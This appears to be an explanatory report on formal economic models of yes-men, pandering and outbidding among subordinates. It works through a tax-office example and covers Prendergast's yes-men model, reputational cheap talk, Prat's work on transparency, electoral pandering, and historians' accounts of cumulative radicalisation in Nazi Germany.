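# Formal models of yes-men, pandering and outbidding among subordinates

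## Superiors, subordinates and private information: the terms and the question

Formal models of yes-men, pandering and outbidding describe mathematically how subordinates behave when a superior decides their future but knows less than they do. Economists and political scientists use them to work out how far advice and actions shift toward what the superior seems to want. Suppose the head of a tax office asks three deputies how high to set next year's collection target, and everyone knows she leans toward a steep rise. All three have studied the districts and privately think a rise of 10 per cent is right. The first deputy's bonus depends on her opinion of his judgment, so he wants to be close to her figure and says 14. The second is new, fears that a low number will make him look not up to the job, and says 15. The third wants the vacant post above him, so he waits for the other two to answer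 and then says 18.

### What the superior cannot see

Economists call the superior the principal and the subordinate the agent. The superior can be one person or a group, such as a board, a party or an electorate, as long as it sets the rewards and relies on others for information or action. Problems arise because the two sides want partly different things and the superior sees only part of what matters.

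The superior may be unable to see how hard a subordinate works. In the basic model, set out in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the subordinate accepts, he chooses an action, and the outcome usually depends on luck as well. Suppose hard work raises a deputy's chance of meeting his target from 40 to 70 per cent, and he values the evenings he would lose at 3,000 euros. A bonus for meeting the target must then be at least 10,000 euros to make him work, because working raises his expected bonus by 30 per cent of its value. Even then he misses the target three years in ten through no fault of his own, and a cautious man will want compensation for that risk. The Nobel Prize (2018) summary of Bengt Holmström's work explains that the optimal contract weighs this risk against the incentive. Holmström later extended the analysis to employees who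 work for promotion as well as pay, and to jobs with many tasks, only some of which the superior observes.

Hidden knowledge is a different problem. The three deputies in the tax office have already done the work, but the head doesn't know what number each of them has in mind, and a bonus for effort will not make them reveal it. She could pay them according to how good their advice turned out to be, but often that isn't clear in time. Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, gives software, films and academic papers as examples of work whose quality nobody can observe directly, or only in the distant future, while the worker needs to be paid now. Firms then use subjective evaluation, in which a superior's judgment determines pay or promotion because no objective measure can be written into the contract. The reward may be a bonus, a larger budget,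 or the approval scores that developers use to train some AI systems.

Subjective evaluation matters here because it gives subordinates a reason to influence the superior's opinion. Evidence about it was long thin. Prendergast (1999) surveyed the field in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* and found considerable evidence that people respond to pay for performance, less evidence that firms design contracts as theory predicts, and that little was known about how employers motivate workers whose output is hard to measure.

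### Beliefs, equilibrium and signals

Most of the models assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what someone believes before a new report arrives) with the reliability of the new evidence. Suppose the right target is either high or low, and past experience suggests that it is high in 70 years out of 100. A deputy runs a survey of the districts that gives the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, and this year the result is "low". In the 70 "high" years the survey would wrongly show "low" 14 times, and in the 30 "low" years it would rightly show "low" 24 times. The low target is therefore right in 24 of the 38 years in which the survey shows "low", or about 63 per cent. The deputy should now favour the low target, and so should his superior if she hears the result.

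The superior chooses correctly in 70 years out of 100 if she always follows the prior, and in 80 if her deputy reports his survey honestly. If he says "high" whatever the survey shows, she is still right in only 70, because a report that never varies with the evidence gives her no reason to change her belief.

However, a deputy who agrees with the boss is not necessarily flattering him. If the prior that the high target is right rises to 90 per cent, the survey will show "low" wrongly 18 times in 100 and rightly 8 times, so the low target is right only 31 per cent of the time after a "low" result. An honest deputy who had to name one target would name the high one, against his own survey. Several models depend on distinguishing this kind of deference from the self-serving kind, though the two can look identical in practice.

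An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Models of advice also require the superior's beliefs to fit her subordinates' behaviour, so she understands how they slant their reports. For example, if she knows that an ambitious deputy always adds 4 points to his true estimate, she reads his 14 as 10. But if he one day reports a plain 10, she reads it as 6 and thinks him timid. He therefore keeps adding 4, even though it deceives no one. The superior loses more when deputies with different evidence all give the same figure, which economists call pooling, because she cannot recover their true estimates by subtraction.

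The word "signal" has two senses in this literature. It can mean a piece of noisy evidence about the truth, like the survey, or an action that reveals something about the person who takes it. Signalling in the second sense works through cost. Suppose the third deputy wants to prove that he believes in the head's policy, and that promotion is worth 10 to a believer and to an opportunist alike. Enforcing each point of excess harshness costs a believer 1 and an opportunist, who hates the complaints, 2. An excess of 4 points proves nothing, because an opportunist would accept a cost of 8 for a promotion worth 10. An excess slightly above 5 points costs an opportunist more than the promotion is worth but still leaves a believer better off. The head can therefore infer belief from an excess of 6, but taxpayers bear the extra harshness, which serves only to identify a loyal official.

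Cheap talk, by contrast, is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make. Both men can declare their devotion, so both do, and she learns nothing from it. She can still learn from cheap talk when her interests overlap with the speaker's, for example when the deputy would himself have to face the riot that an excessive target provokes.

When there are several subordinates, their actions are strategic complements if more of an action by one makes more of it worthwhile for the others, and strategic substitutes if it makes less worthwhile. Suppose two deputies would each slant a report by 2 points if alone. If the head judges each by comparison with the other, each may add half of his colleague's slant to his own 2 points. Their slants rise from 2 to 3, then 3.5, then 3.75, and settle at 4, because 4 equals 2 plus half of 4. If she instead needs only one zealous report to feel reassured,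 each cuts his 2 points by half of his colleague's slant, and they settle at about 1.3. Their private motives are the same in both cases, but their reports end up three times as far from the truth in the first.

### Distortion, and when it runs away

The models use different terms, so comparing them requires a common measure. Distortion is the gap between what a subordinate says or does and what he would say or do if only his superior's informed interest counted, meaning what she would want if she had seen his evidence. In the tax office, the benchmark is 10 and the three deputies' distortions are 4, 5 and 8. Distortion is not a moral measure, since a subordinate who accurately carries out a cruel superior's considered wish has a distortion of zero, while one who softens the order out of pity has a positive distortion. Distortion can also be large when nobody is deceived, as with the deputy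 who adds 4 to every estimate.

Limited pandering is distortion that settles at some level, like that of the deputies who stop at 4. Runaway escalation is distortion that grows from round to round until something outside the model stops it, such as an empty treasury or a revolt. If each deputy matches the other's last excess and adds 2 more, the sequence runs 2, 4, 6, 8 and reaches 20 at the tenth step. The size of a distortion is a poor guide to which kind it is. A distortion of 40 that hasn't changed for years is limited, while one of 3 that was 2 last month and 1 the month before may be the start of a runaway. Strategic complementarity alone doesn't determine the kind either, since the distortions of the deputies who stop at 4 are also strategic complements. Stating the exact conditions requires the full set of models.

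### Why the question is asked

The question comes from historians of Nazi Germany. Hans Mommsen coined the term "cumulative radicalization", which Kershaw (1995), in *The concept of "cumulative radicalisation"*, explains as forces inside the regime constantly pushing each other into ever more radical measures that became increasingly hard to deflect. Ian Kershaw took his phrase "working towards the Führer" from a 1934 speech in which an official told his audience not to wait for orders but to work along the lines the leader would wish, with legal confirmation afterwards as the reward. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, uses that passage to describe a manner of government in which subordinates anticipated vague wishes and rivals competed to fulfil them first. In a Yad Vashem interview, *Prof. Hans Mommsen* (1997), Mommsen stressed unending rivalry between party chieftains, the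 absence of any body that could settle their disputes, and Hitler's habit of shielding violent radicals from legal punishment. Their account is already close to a model, with a superior who has vague wishes, rewards that follow the deed, and little penalty for going too far. It doesn't separate the effects of these features, which a formal model can do by changing one assumption at a time.

People in nearly every organisation guess at their superiors' wishes, but very few organisations radicalise. In the interview published as Vision's *Final Solutions*, Kershaw remarked that many staff at the University of Sheffield, where he worked, would say they were working toward the vice chancellor by trying to put a mission statement into practice. For Kershaw, the difference lay in a leader who stood for major ideological goals. Ebner's *Leader-Follower Dynamics in Violent Regimes* argues that identity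 fusion, a state in which personal and group identity become one, drives cumulative radicalisation more than shared ideology does, above all where people feel threatened. Neither explanation needs rivalry over rewards, which is central to the economic models.

Economists have applied the rivalry explanation to this same history. Breton and Wintrobe (1986), in *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited*, proposed that superiors in the Nazi bureaucracy achieved their aims by letting its parts compete and by trading informal payments for informal services, rather than by giving rigid orders. Volckart (2003), in *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39*, made the assumptions of Wintrobe's later version of the argument explicit and checked them against ministry files. In Volckart's model, four economic policy agencies offer programmes to a single buyer, Hitler, who in return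 grants rights to control a branch of business and draw income from it. Competition for one buyer should push the programmes ever closer to his wishes.

Volckart found that the agencies competed over jurisdiction but did not adapt their programmes. When Hitler turned to Göring's plan for economic self-sufficiency, the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, should under the model have answered with an even more radical plan, but he did not. The corporation that ran farming and the food trade, meanwhile, threatened grocers' representatives with concentration camps in a quarrel over which association should enrol the shops. Volckart attributes this behaviour to the way Hitler rewarded people. Agencies that lost his favour usually kept their income, so they had little reason to study his wishes. He also tended to back whoever had seized powers most ruthlessly, which led agencies to do the same.

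Economic policy may be a poor place to look for Kershaw's mechanism, though. Volckart's model assumes, following Wintrobe, that a ruler of this type seeks power and has no fixed preferences among economic programmes. His officials therefore had less to guess at than in racial policy, from which Kershaw and Mommsen take their main cases. Kershaw describes two provincial chiefs in occupied Poland who entered a "competition in brutality" to report their territories fully German, although this was allegedly the opposite of what Hitler wanted. If so, they went further than even he wanted, and their conduct counts as distortion in the sense defined above. Rivalry can therefore produce escalation in one part of a regime and competition for bureaucratic territory in another, and the difference seems to depend on what the superior rewards and tolerates.

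This report covers nine families of models. The first involve one subordinate and one superior, and later ones add several subordinates who watch, copy or try to outdo one another. The last family is about the superior's choice of whom to employ.

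## Yes-men: agreeing with the boss when the boss's judgment sets the pay

The first deputy in the tax office slants his figure because his bonus depends on the head's opinion of his judgment. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, argued that a firm can create yes-men simply by trying to get its employees to work, even if their bosses aren't vain. Under subjective evaluation, the reward that makes a worker work hard also gives him a reason to conform to his supervisor's opinion, even when the firm would rather have the truth.

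### How paying for effort buys agreement

The economist Robin Hanson restates the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A boss needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for part of a design. An employee can produce a noisy estimate of it, and the harder he works, the less noisy it is. The boss has a noisier estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number than these two estimates reveal, she can only check his report against her own estimate, so she pays him more the closer the two are.

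Suppose the tax office has to choose a target again in a later year, and nobody favours any figure in advance (a flat prior). If the deputy studies the districts properly, his figure has a variance (average squared error) of 1, so he is typically wrong by about 1 point. The head's own figure has a variance of 4, so she is typically wrong by about 2 points. She cuts his bonus by 500 euros times the squared gap, in points, between his report and her figure.

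If the deputy studies, the expected squared gap is 5, which is his variance plus hers. If he only skims the files, his variance is 6 and the expected gap is 10. Studying therefore saves him 2,500 euros on average, so he will do it if he values the lost evenings at 2,000. The head's figure is a useful check on his work even though it is less accurate than his careful one, because both are estimating the same true value and a careful estimate is closer to hers on average. He also has no reason to lie, because he doesn't know in which direction she is wrong. His best guess of her figure is therefore the same as his best guess of the truth, and if his study shows 10, he reports 10.

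Now suppose a colleague tells him that the head is thinking of 6, and that this rumour reports her view with an error of variance 1. As evidence about the right target, the rumour contains both her error and the colleague's, so its variance is 5. Under the usual rule, each piece of evidence is weighted by one divided by its variance, so the deputy's honest estimate is (10 + 6/5) / 1.2, or 9.33. He moves slightly towards her view because it is some evidence about the truth.

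His bonus depends on her figure, however, and the rumour predicts that figure with a variance of 1, compared with 5 for his study. He therefore reverses the weights, putting one sixth on his own evidence and five sixths on the rumour, and the report that best matches her view is 6.67. His distortion is the difference between 9.33 and 6.67, or about 2.7 points.

The rumour also weakens his incentive to study the districts, which the bonus was meant to encourage. If he has studied them, hearing the rumour reduces the expected squared gap from 5 to 0.83. That is worth about 2,080 euros to him, so he will spend up to that much on lunches and corridor conversations to hear it. Once he has heard it, studying the districts reduces the gap only from 0.91 to 0.83 and earns him 38 euros. To make him study, the head would have to deduct at least 26,400 euros per point, 66 times the 400 that would be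 enough if he had heard nothing.

### What the head can recover from a slanted report

If the head knows the weights and gave him the figure of 6 herself, she can undo the slant: 6 × 6.67 − 5 × 6 = 10, which is what he found. But this only works while the corrected figure has no effect on his pay. If she starts to judge him by the distance between her 6 and the corrected 10, he will slant further and report 6.11, so that her correction produces 6.67. If she corrects for that too, he will report 6.02. Eventually his reports are so close to 6 that rounding erases his evidence.

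The boss usually knows her own view but not exactly what the subordinate heard about it. Correcting for his slant then multiplies any error in the rumour by five, and the figure she recovers has a variance of 26. Adding it to her own evidence reduces her variance from 4 to about 3.5, whereas his unslanted figure would have reduced it to 0.8.

A head who suspects nothing treats 6.67 as an independent finding with a variance of 1. If her own figure is 6, combining the two gives her 6.53, while his true finding would have taken her to 9.2. A head who knows the weights but not the rumour also settles on 6.53, because the figure she recovers is too unreliable to move her far. But the unsuspecting head also underestimates her uncertainty, thinking her variance is 0.8 when it is more than four times that.

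### Why a firm may stop paying for performance

Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to avoid incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. In the tax office example, a deputy on a flat salary has no reason to study the files carefully or to slant his report, so he skims them and reports what he sees. This is worse for the head than careful study, but better than paying a bonus once her view has leaked.

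| Arrangement | What the deputy does | Variance of the head's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | Nothing | 4 |
| Flat salary | Skims the files, reports honestly | 2.4 |
| Bonus for agreement, her view hidden | Studies, reports honestly | 0.8 |
| Bonus for agreement, her view leaked | Skims the files, follows the rumour | 3.85 |
| Bonus large enough to make him study, her view leaked | Studies, follows the rumour | 3.47 |

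The head does best by paying a bonus and keeping the secret. If she can't keep it, she should pay a flat salary. In this example, even a very large bonus would then leave her worse off, because the deputy would hide most of what he learns.

Prendergast also found that the wish to conform is likely to make decisions more centralized. The table shows one possible reason. A deputy who skims the files and follows the rumour reduces the head's variance only from 4 to 3.85, so she loses almost nothing by deciding alone and may do better to spend the time on her own research. A head who decides alone because she learns very little from her staff's reports might seem to an outsider to distrust her staff.

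When workers are indifferent to risk, the ordinary problem of unobserved effort mostly disappears, but these losses remain. They persist in Prendergast's model because the bonus changes what the deputy says as well as how hard he works.

### Could a better contract or a competitive market solve it?

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that the firm does not have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that under optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts, the worker exerts effort and reports truthfully, so the firm loses nothing.

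In the tax office, the head can use a simple version of such a contract. The deputy submits two numbers, what he found and what he heard, and she pays him according to how close the best combination of the two comes to her own figure. The formula now makes the adjustment he would otherwise make himself, so he gains nothing by hiding the 10 or the 6. She still has to deduct 26,400 euros per point to make him study, but she can compensate him by adding the expected deduction of 22,000 euros to his salary.

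Under this contract, the deputy has to admit that he listens to gossip, and the head has to state her own view truthfully, although she would save money by naming a figure far from his. If he misses her figure by 2 points through bad luck, he owes 105,600 euros. The objection therefore proves that paying for effort doesn't necessarily produce yes-men, but few employers could use my simple version of the contract without replacing the subjective judgment on which the evaluation rests.

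Part of the problem returns in later models. In *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022), a principal pays an adviser to research a project, and the payment tempts her to misreport the strength of her findings, but not their direction. She understates them for cheap projects, so the principal commits to ignoring mild, "Yes-Man" recommendations. She overstates them for expensive projects, so he commits to ignoring extreme ones. Even the best contract in this model therefore discards some sound advice. Nyman and Cummins's *Yes Men in Tournaments* shows that contests ranking employees against each other can also produce yes-men.

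Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues from a free-market position that firms with yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, which lacks this feedback. This is plausible when bad advice soon shows up in the accounts, but Prendergast's model applies to cases in which nobody learns the truth in time, so the market also reacts late. Competition also removes only firms that do worse than their rivals. If every firm in an industry has to rely on supervisors' judgment, yes-men raise costs for all of them and bankrupt none in particular. Block's comparison is more persuasive for a ministry or a dictatorship, which can survive bad decisions for much longer than a firm.

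### Favouritism and agreement on matters unrelated to work

In the 1993 model, the boss rewards agreement because it is evidence of effort. Supervisors may also reward people because they like them. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who privately observes a worker's performance. The supervisor's own satisfaction rises with the pay of a worker he likes and falls with the pay of one he dislikes. Management has its own noisy information about the worker and fines the supervisor according to the squared gap between that information and his report on the worker.

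The supervisor's bias then equals his liking for the worker times the weight of his report in the worker's pay, divided by the fine rate. Suppose he values an extra euro for the worker as much as 40 cents for himself, the report has a weight of 0.5, and the fine rate is 0.1. He then overstates the worker's performance by 2 points. If the firm doubles the weight of his report to motivate the worker, the overstatement doubles to 4. Prendergast and Topel cite a study of Navy supervisors who distorted their ratings to get the outcomes they wanted.

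Favouritism exposes workers to arbitrary pay, for which they want compensation, and puts people in the wrong jobs. The firm may therefore weaken incentive pay and rely more on measures that supervisors can't corrupt, such as seniority, even though seniority is a poor indicator of performance. But supervisors enjoy having power over others' pay, and if the firm can charge them for it, for example through lower salaries, it may do best to strengthen incentives and accept the favouritism.

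Prendergast and Topel treat the supervisor's liking for a worker as given, but a worker can try to earn it. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014), in *Ingratiation*, tested this in a laboratory in Lyon with 500 students. Participants first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. In each round, the experimenters then formed new groups of one boss and three workers. The workers learned the boss's opinion on one topic and answered two general-knowledge questions. The boss, who earned a fixed 12 points, could look at the workers' scores and opinions before giving 10 points to one worker and 5 to each of the others.

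In the baseline, workers could not change their opinions. In the "Ingratiation" treatment, they could change them privately before the boss saw them, and the boss knew they could. In the "Random" treatment, they could also change their opinions, but chance decided who got the 10 points, so agreeing with the boss did not make a worker more likely to get them.

When their opinions differed from the boss's, workers moved closer in 56.6 per cent of cases under Ingratiation and in 31.6 per cent under Random. They matched the boss exactly in 11.2 and 4.6 per cent of cases respectively. Robin and colleagues also computed an index of the share of the original gap each worker closed, so that someone who moves from 40 points away to 10 scores 0.75. The average was 0.42 under Ingratiation and 0.19 under Random. The difference between the treatments measures agreement for gain. Workers also moved substantially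 towards the boss under Random, which the experimenters attribute to a taste for conformity or to people learning from one another.

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), an earlier version of the study, reports how the bosses chose. Having the opinion closest to the boss's raised a worker's chance of the high payoff by about 22 percentage points in the baseline, but by only 10 points when workers could change their opinions. Bosses therefore gave less weight to agreement that might be fake, but did not ignore it. Of the 71 bosses whose choices the researchers could classify, 21 responded only to scores, 24 to both scores and opinions, 11 only to opinions, and 15 to neither.

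The researchers also tried three remedies. Charging workers 1 point for changing an opinion raised the share who kept theirs from 37 to 64 per cent. When the boss's own pay depended on the workers' scores, a sole top scorer won the high payoff in 84 per cent of cases instead of 68, although bosses still favoured those who agreed with them and workers conformed as much as before. The third remedy, a more accurate measure of ability, made performance count for more according to the 2012 paper, but had little effect according to the published article.

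Robin and colleagues recognise that the experiment doesn't test the 1993 mechanism directly. A boss learns nothing about the job from a worker's taste in reggae, and a boss on fixed pay has no financial reason to reward agreement. The high and low payoffs also differed by only about 28 cents, and nobody worked with the same boss for long. But the results do show that people adjust their stated views to those of whoever sets their pay, and that many evaluators reward them for it even without a reason to.

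### What happens when the boss also has a boss

In the 1993 model, the boss should hide her opinion until the reports are in. Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear to their staff and encourage them to talk to one another. He suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that most of them themselves have superiors who judge them by comparing their opinions with their subordinates' too. A manager whose staff all disagree with him looks incompetent, so he makes sure they know what he thinks, while also trying to appear open to dissent. Hanson offers no data for this, but it would explain why bosses so often reveal the opinions their subordinates want to know.

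Prendergast and Topel's supervisor is in a similar position, because management checks his reports against its own information, so he tries to guess what it knows. Suppose everyone expects a performance of 10 and he observes 16. If half the variation in what he observes reflects talent and half is error, his best guess is that management saw 13, so he reports 13. He will therefore understate good performance and overstate poor performance, as psychologists have often observed in real ratings. His report is still honest, because 13 is also his best estimate of the truth. It becomes pandering if he learns what management actually saw and reports that instead.

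Small adjustments of this kind add up over several levels. Suppose an inspector finds 10, the minister at the top thinks 6, and everyone in between knows her view. If each of four levels moves the report 30 per cent of the remaining way to the minister's view, the figure falls to 8.8, then 7.96, then 7.37, and reaches her as 6.96. About 24 per cent of the original difference is left, although no level moved the figure by more than 1.2 points. After ten levels, 3 per cent would be left.

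In the 1960s Gordon Tullock, Anthony Downs and Oliver Williamson made a related argument about "control loss", the weakening of a leader's control as orders and information pass through a hierarchy. If each level carries out 90 per cent of what the level above wants, four levels deliver 66 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to conforming reports, but a minister may notice when control loss gives her less than she asked for, whereas reports that repeat her own opinion look like confirmation.

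Subordinates may also hide bad news when the superior has no opinion. Suppose a project leader will earn 10,000 euros if his project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and halfway through he learns that its chance of success has fallen to 30 per cent. If he reports this, his superior will cancel the project and he will get nothing. If he stays silent, he will earn 3,000 euros on average, so she would have to pay him at least that much to report the problem. But rewarding him for reporting failure reduces what he loses by failing, which weakens his incentive to prevent it.

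The minister could recover the 10 by bypassing the managers and asking the inspector directly, but she could then also discover that an inspector is more able than his manager. A manager who fears this has a reason to hire weaker inspectors or keep them away from her. People may also avoid bad news even when no one rewards them for it. Bénabou, in *Groupthink*, models people whose present happiness depends on what they expect to happen, so they can gain from ignoring bad signs. Their denial spreads when it harms others, because a colleague's mistakes make the future bleaker and the truth harder to face, but it is self-limiting when it benefits others.

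Conformity of this kind moves a report toward the minister's view and never beyond it, however many levels the report passes through, but her confidence in that view may grow without limit. Suppose her own figure of 6 has a variance of 4, so that she thinks the right answer probably lies between 2 and 10. Five deputies then report 6 because they have heard that she favours it, so their reports contain no new information. If she treats the reports as independent findings with a variance of 1 each, her variance falls to 0.19 and she now thinks the answer lies between 5.1 and 6.9. If the same thing happens the next year, her variance falls to about 0.1.

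Her confidence makes honest advice less effective. A sincere report of 10 would have moved her from 6 to 9.2 at the start, but after the first five echoes it moves her only to 6.64. Some of this loss occurs even with honest deputies. If a deputy has heard the rumour, his honest estimate of 9.33 already allows for her opinion. If she then averages his figure with her own, she counts her opinion twice and arrives at 8.67 instead of 9.2. She would do better to ask him what he found in the districts before asking what he recommends.

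## Pandering: giving the expected answer to protect a reputation

The second deputy in the tax office says 15 only to protect his reputation. Economists call this motive career concerns, meaning the wish to look able or loyal to whoever decides one's future, even when no bonus is at stake. Career concerns can make people work harder, but they can also make them pander, that is, slant their advice or actions toward what they think the audience favours, against their own evidence.

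### Working for a reputation

Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed a worker whose ability nobody knows at the start. Employers infer it from his results, which also depend on his effort and luck, and pay him accordingly. Suppose the talent of new deputies and the luck in a year's collections both have a variance of 4. The head then credits half of any unexpected revenue to talent, so each extra point a new deputy collects by working late raises her estimate of his talent by half a point. In his second year an extra point raises it by only a third of a point, and in his third by a quarter, because she already knows more about his talent.

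The head allows for this, as she does for the deputy who always adds 4 points, but a newcomer who went home early would look less able than he is. He stops adding evenings when the gain in reputation from another one is no longer worth the effort. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm a firm, depending on how closely the manager's return on his own human capital matches the firm's financial return. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model, but the qualitative results did not change.

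### Advice from someone who wants to look well informed

Suppose the deputy gives advice instead of collecting revenue. The head must choose between a steep and a modest rise, and everyone initially gives the steep rise a 70 per cent chance of being right. Half the deputies can work out the right answer, the other half only guess, and no deputy knows which sort he is. A deputy's evidence is therefore correct three times out of four. If the evidence favours the modest rise, that rise has a 56 per cent chance of being right, and an honest deputy would recommend it.

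Suppose the head expects honest advice but will never learn which rise was right. Of 100 deputies, 60 will recommend the steep rise, and 35 of those are able, so she puts the chance that a deputy who says "steep" is able at 58 per cent. Only 15 of the 40 who recommend the modest rise are able, so she puts the chance for a deputy who says "modest" at 37.5 per cent. A deputy who wants to look able therefore says "steep" whatever he has found. Once the head understands this, she learns nothing from his advice and still puts the chance that he is able at 50 per cent.

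Honesty is better for the deputy's reputation if his superior later finds out which rise was right. She then puts the chance that he is able at 67 per cent if he was right and at zero if he was wrong, because able deputies are never wrong. If his evidence favours the modest rise, he can expect a reputation of 37.5 per cent for recommending it and 29 per cent for recommending the steep one.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, studied advisers whose evaluator does learn the truth. They found that when there are only two possible answers, advisers report honestly as long as the prior doesn't favour one answer too strongly. These deputies are honest only if the prior on the steep rise is between 25 and 75 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, a deputy with evidence for the modest rise still thinks the steep one more likely, so he says "steep" in order to be right. This does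 no harm if the head has only one deputy, because she would choose the steep rise even if she knew what he had found. But if two deputies independently found evidence for the modest rise, it would be right with a probability of 69 per cent, and the head wouldn't learn of their evidence because both would say "steep".

When findings lie on a scale, as they usually do, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium. Suppose everyone expects the right rise to be about 10, with a variance of 4, and the deputy's study, with a variance of 1, shows 14. His best estimate is 13.2, because a result so far from 10 is probably partly error. If the head takes reports at face value, the deputy will claim to have found 13.2, since that figure is likely to look more accurate once the right rise is known. If she corrects for this, he has a new reason to adjust his report,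 so she can't learn exactly what he found.

In this example the deputy can still credibly tell the head whether his finding was above or below 10. Ottaviani and Sørensen (1999), in *Professional Advice*, had already found that such experts can convey the direction of their information but not its intensity. The exact finding would have reduced the variance of the head's estimate from 4 to 0.8, whereas the direction alone reduces it to about 2. At worst, this kind of pandering makes the advice worthless and leaves her with her prior.

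Ottaviani and Sørensen show that consulting several experts at once doesn't make them more honest if they have independent evidence and care about their relative reputations. Each behaves as they would alone, although the proof excludes contests in which only the expert with the best reputation is rewarded. Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, finds that a superior ignores even a very well-informed adviser if and only if her own prior information is of middling quality.

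Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Reporters wanted evaluators to think they were well informed, and evaluators checked each report against the truth. The experimenters varied how uncertain the truth was and what evaluators believed about the reporters' strategy. As the theory predicts, reporters were more often truthful when there was more uncertainty and when evaluators assumed that reports were truthful, though not all the behaviour fitted the theory. Tests outside the laboratory are harder because researchers must know what an expert privately knew to measure what the expert left out. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that such data are rarely available.

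### Showing the action and showing the result

The example suggests that the head should find out as much as possible about results, but not necessarily that she should watch everything her deputies do. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2002) distinguishes between observing what a subordinate did (transparency of action) and observing how it turned out (transparency of consequence).

Suppose the deputy now sets the target himself. If the head sees his target but never learns whether it was right, he chooses the steep rise to protect his reputation, and he is right 70 per cent of the time. If she sees neither the target nor whether it was right, he gains nothing by going against his evidence, and he is right 75 per cent of the time. Prat shows that observing actions and observing consequences are complements, because the more often the superior observes consequences, the more she can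 observe actions without inducing the subordinate to pander. If the head always sees the target, the deputy will be honest only if she learns the right answer in at least 71 per cent of cases before she judges him.

Letting a superior see a manager's action can do harm even when the superior always sees the consequence. In Prat's example, the world has either changed or stayed the same, with equal probability, and half of all managers are good. A good manager always notices a change, but if nothing has changed his impression is random, as a bad manager's always is. If the superior expects managers to act on their impressions, a manager who acts as if nothing has changed has a 50 per cent chance of being good if he is right and no chance if he is wrong. One who acts as if the world has changed has a 67 per cent chance if he is right and 50 per cent if he is wrong. Acting on a supposed change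 never looks worse and sometimes looks better, so every manager does it, and they are right half the time. If the superior sees only success or failure, managers try to succeed, and they do so five times in eight.

These managers give the answer that a good manager is more likely to reach, even though neither answer is more likely to be right beforehand. If only gifted inspectors could detect hidden fraud, every inspector would have a reason to report some, and the office would raise many alarms even though nobody had asked for any. The damage is limited in Prat's model because the manager has only two actions and can do no worse than ignore what he knows.

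A superior who has promised not to look at a subordinate's action will be tempted to break her promise. Prat shows that the more she could learn about him from the action afterwards, the more likely it is that she should have committed herself not to look. This is a reason to write secrecy into rules. Prat gives the example of Sweden, which at the time of his paper gave citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government had implemented it. His argument assumes that the superior can't pay for performance and, in the main model, that the subordinate doesn't know his own ability.

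### Officials who want to be re-elected

An electorate is a superior that sees policies immediately but their results much later, if ever. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole ask when the public should make decisions itself, when it should leave them to officials who face re-election ("politicians"), and when it should leave them to officials who don't ("judges"). Elections let the public discipline officials and remove bad ones, but they may also lead officials to pander and neglect minorities.

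Suppose the public's favourite policy is right 70 per cent of the time and officials know when it is wrong. A politician who cares only about staying in office always chooses it, so he does no better than a referendum, and his pandering does harm only in the 30 per cent of cases in which the public is mistaken. A judge does what he thinks best, so he serves the public if he shares its interests. Judges are better than such politicians if 80 per cent of them share those interests, but worse if only 60 per cent do.

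Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled a president who wants voters to think him competent. A 2011 Stanford Graduate School of Business article about Shotts's work attributes the president's pandering to an "asymmetric burden of proof", which favours the popular policy when voters are unlikely to learn whether he was right.

With the figures used for the deputies, an incumbent panders when the race is close. Suppose he has evidence for the unpopular policy and his opponent has a 50 per cent chance of being able. If voters learn nothing more, they put the incumbent's chance of being able at 58 per cent if he chooses the popular policy, so he wins, and at 37.5 per cent if he chooses the unpopular one, so he loses. He will pander unless voters learn the result before the election in at least 89 per cent of cases. If the opponent's chance is only 35 per cent, the incumbent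 wins with either policy unless voters learn it was wrong. If it is 60 per cent, he loses with either unless they learn it was right. In both these cases he gains only by being right, so he follows his evidence.

Evidence on American presidents fits this pattern. According to Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics*, Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents whose approval was well above or below average were the most inclined to take unpopular positions. The finding for unpopular presidents is harder to interpret, since taking unpopular positions may have made them unpopular.

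Officials can also pander to many groups at once. In *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, Maskin and Tirole describe an official who spends money on interest groups to show that she shares their concerns. This spending widens the deficit if voters already know how much she likes to spend or can't see its effect on the deficit. If they don't know her preferences but can see the deficit, she may become more frugal than an official who never faces re-election, because a small deficit improves her reputation.

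### Avoiding the answer that a biased adviser would give

An adviser may worry more about looking biased than about looking incompetent, as in Stephen Morris's model of political correctness. Suppose 80 per cent of advisers are fair and the rest are biased and always recommend the steep rise. Both rises are equally likely to be right, and a fair adviser's evidence is correct three times out of four. If fair advisers report honestly, someone who recommends the steep rise has a 67 per cent chance of being fair, while someone who recommends the modest rise is certainly fair. A fair adviser who hopes to influence more important decisions later may therefore recommend the modest rise even when his evidence favours the steep one.

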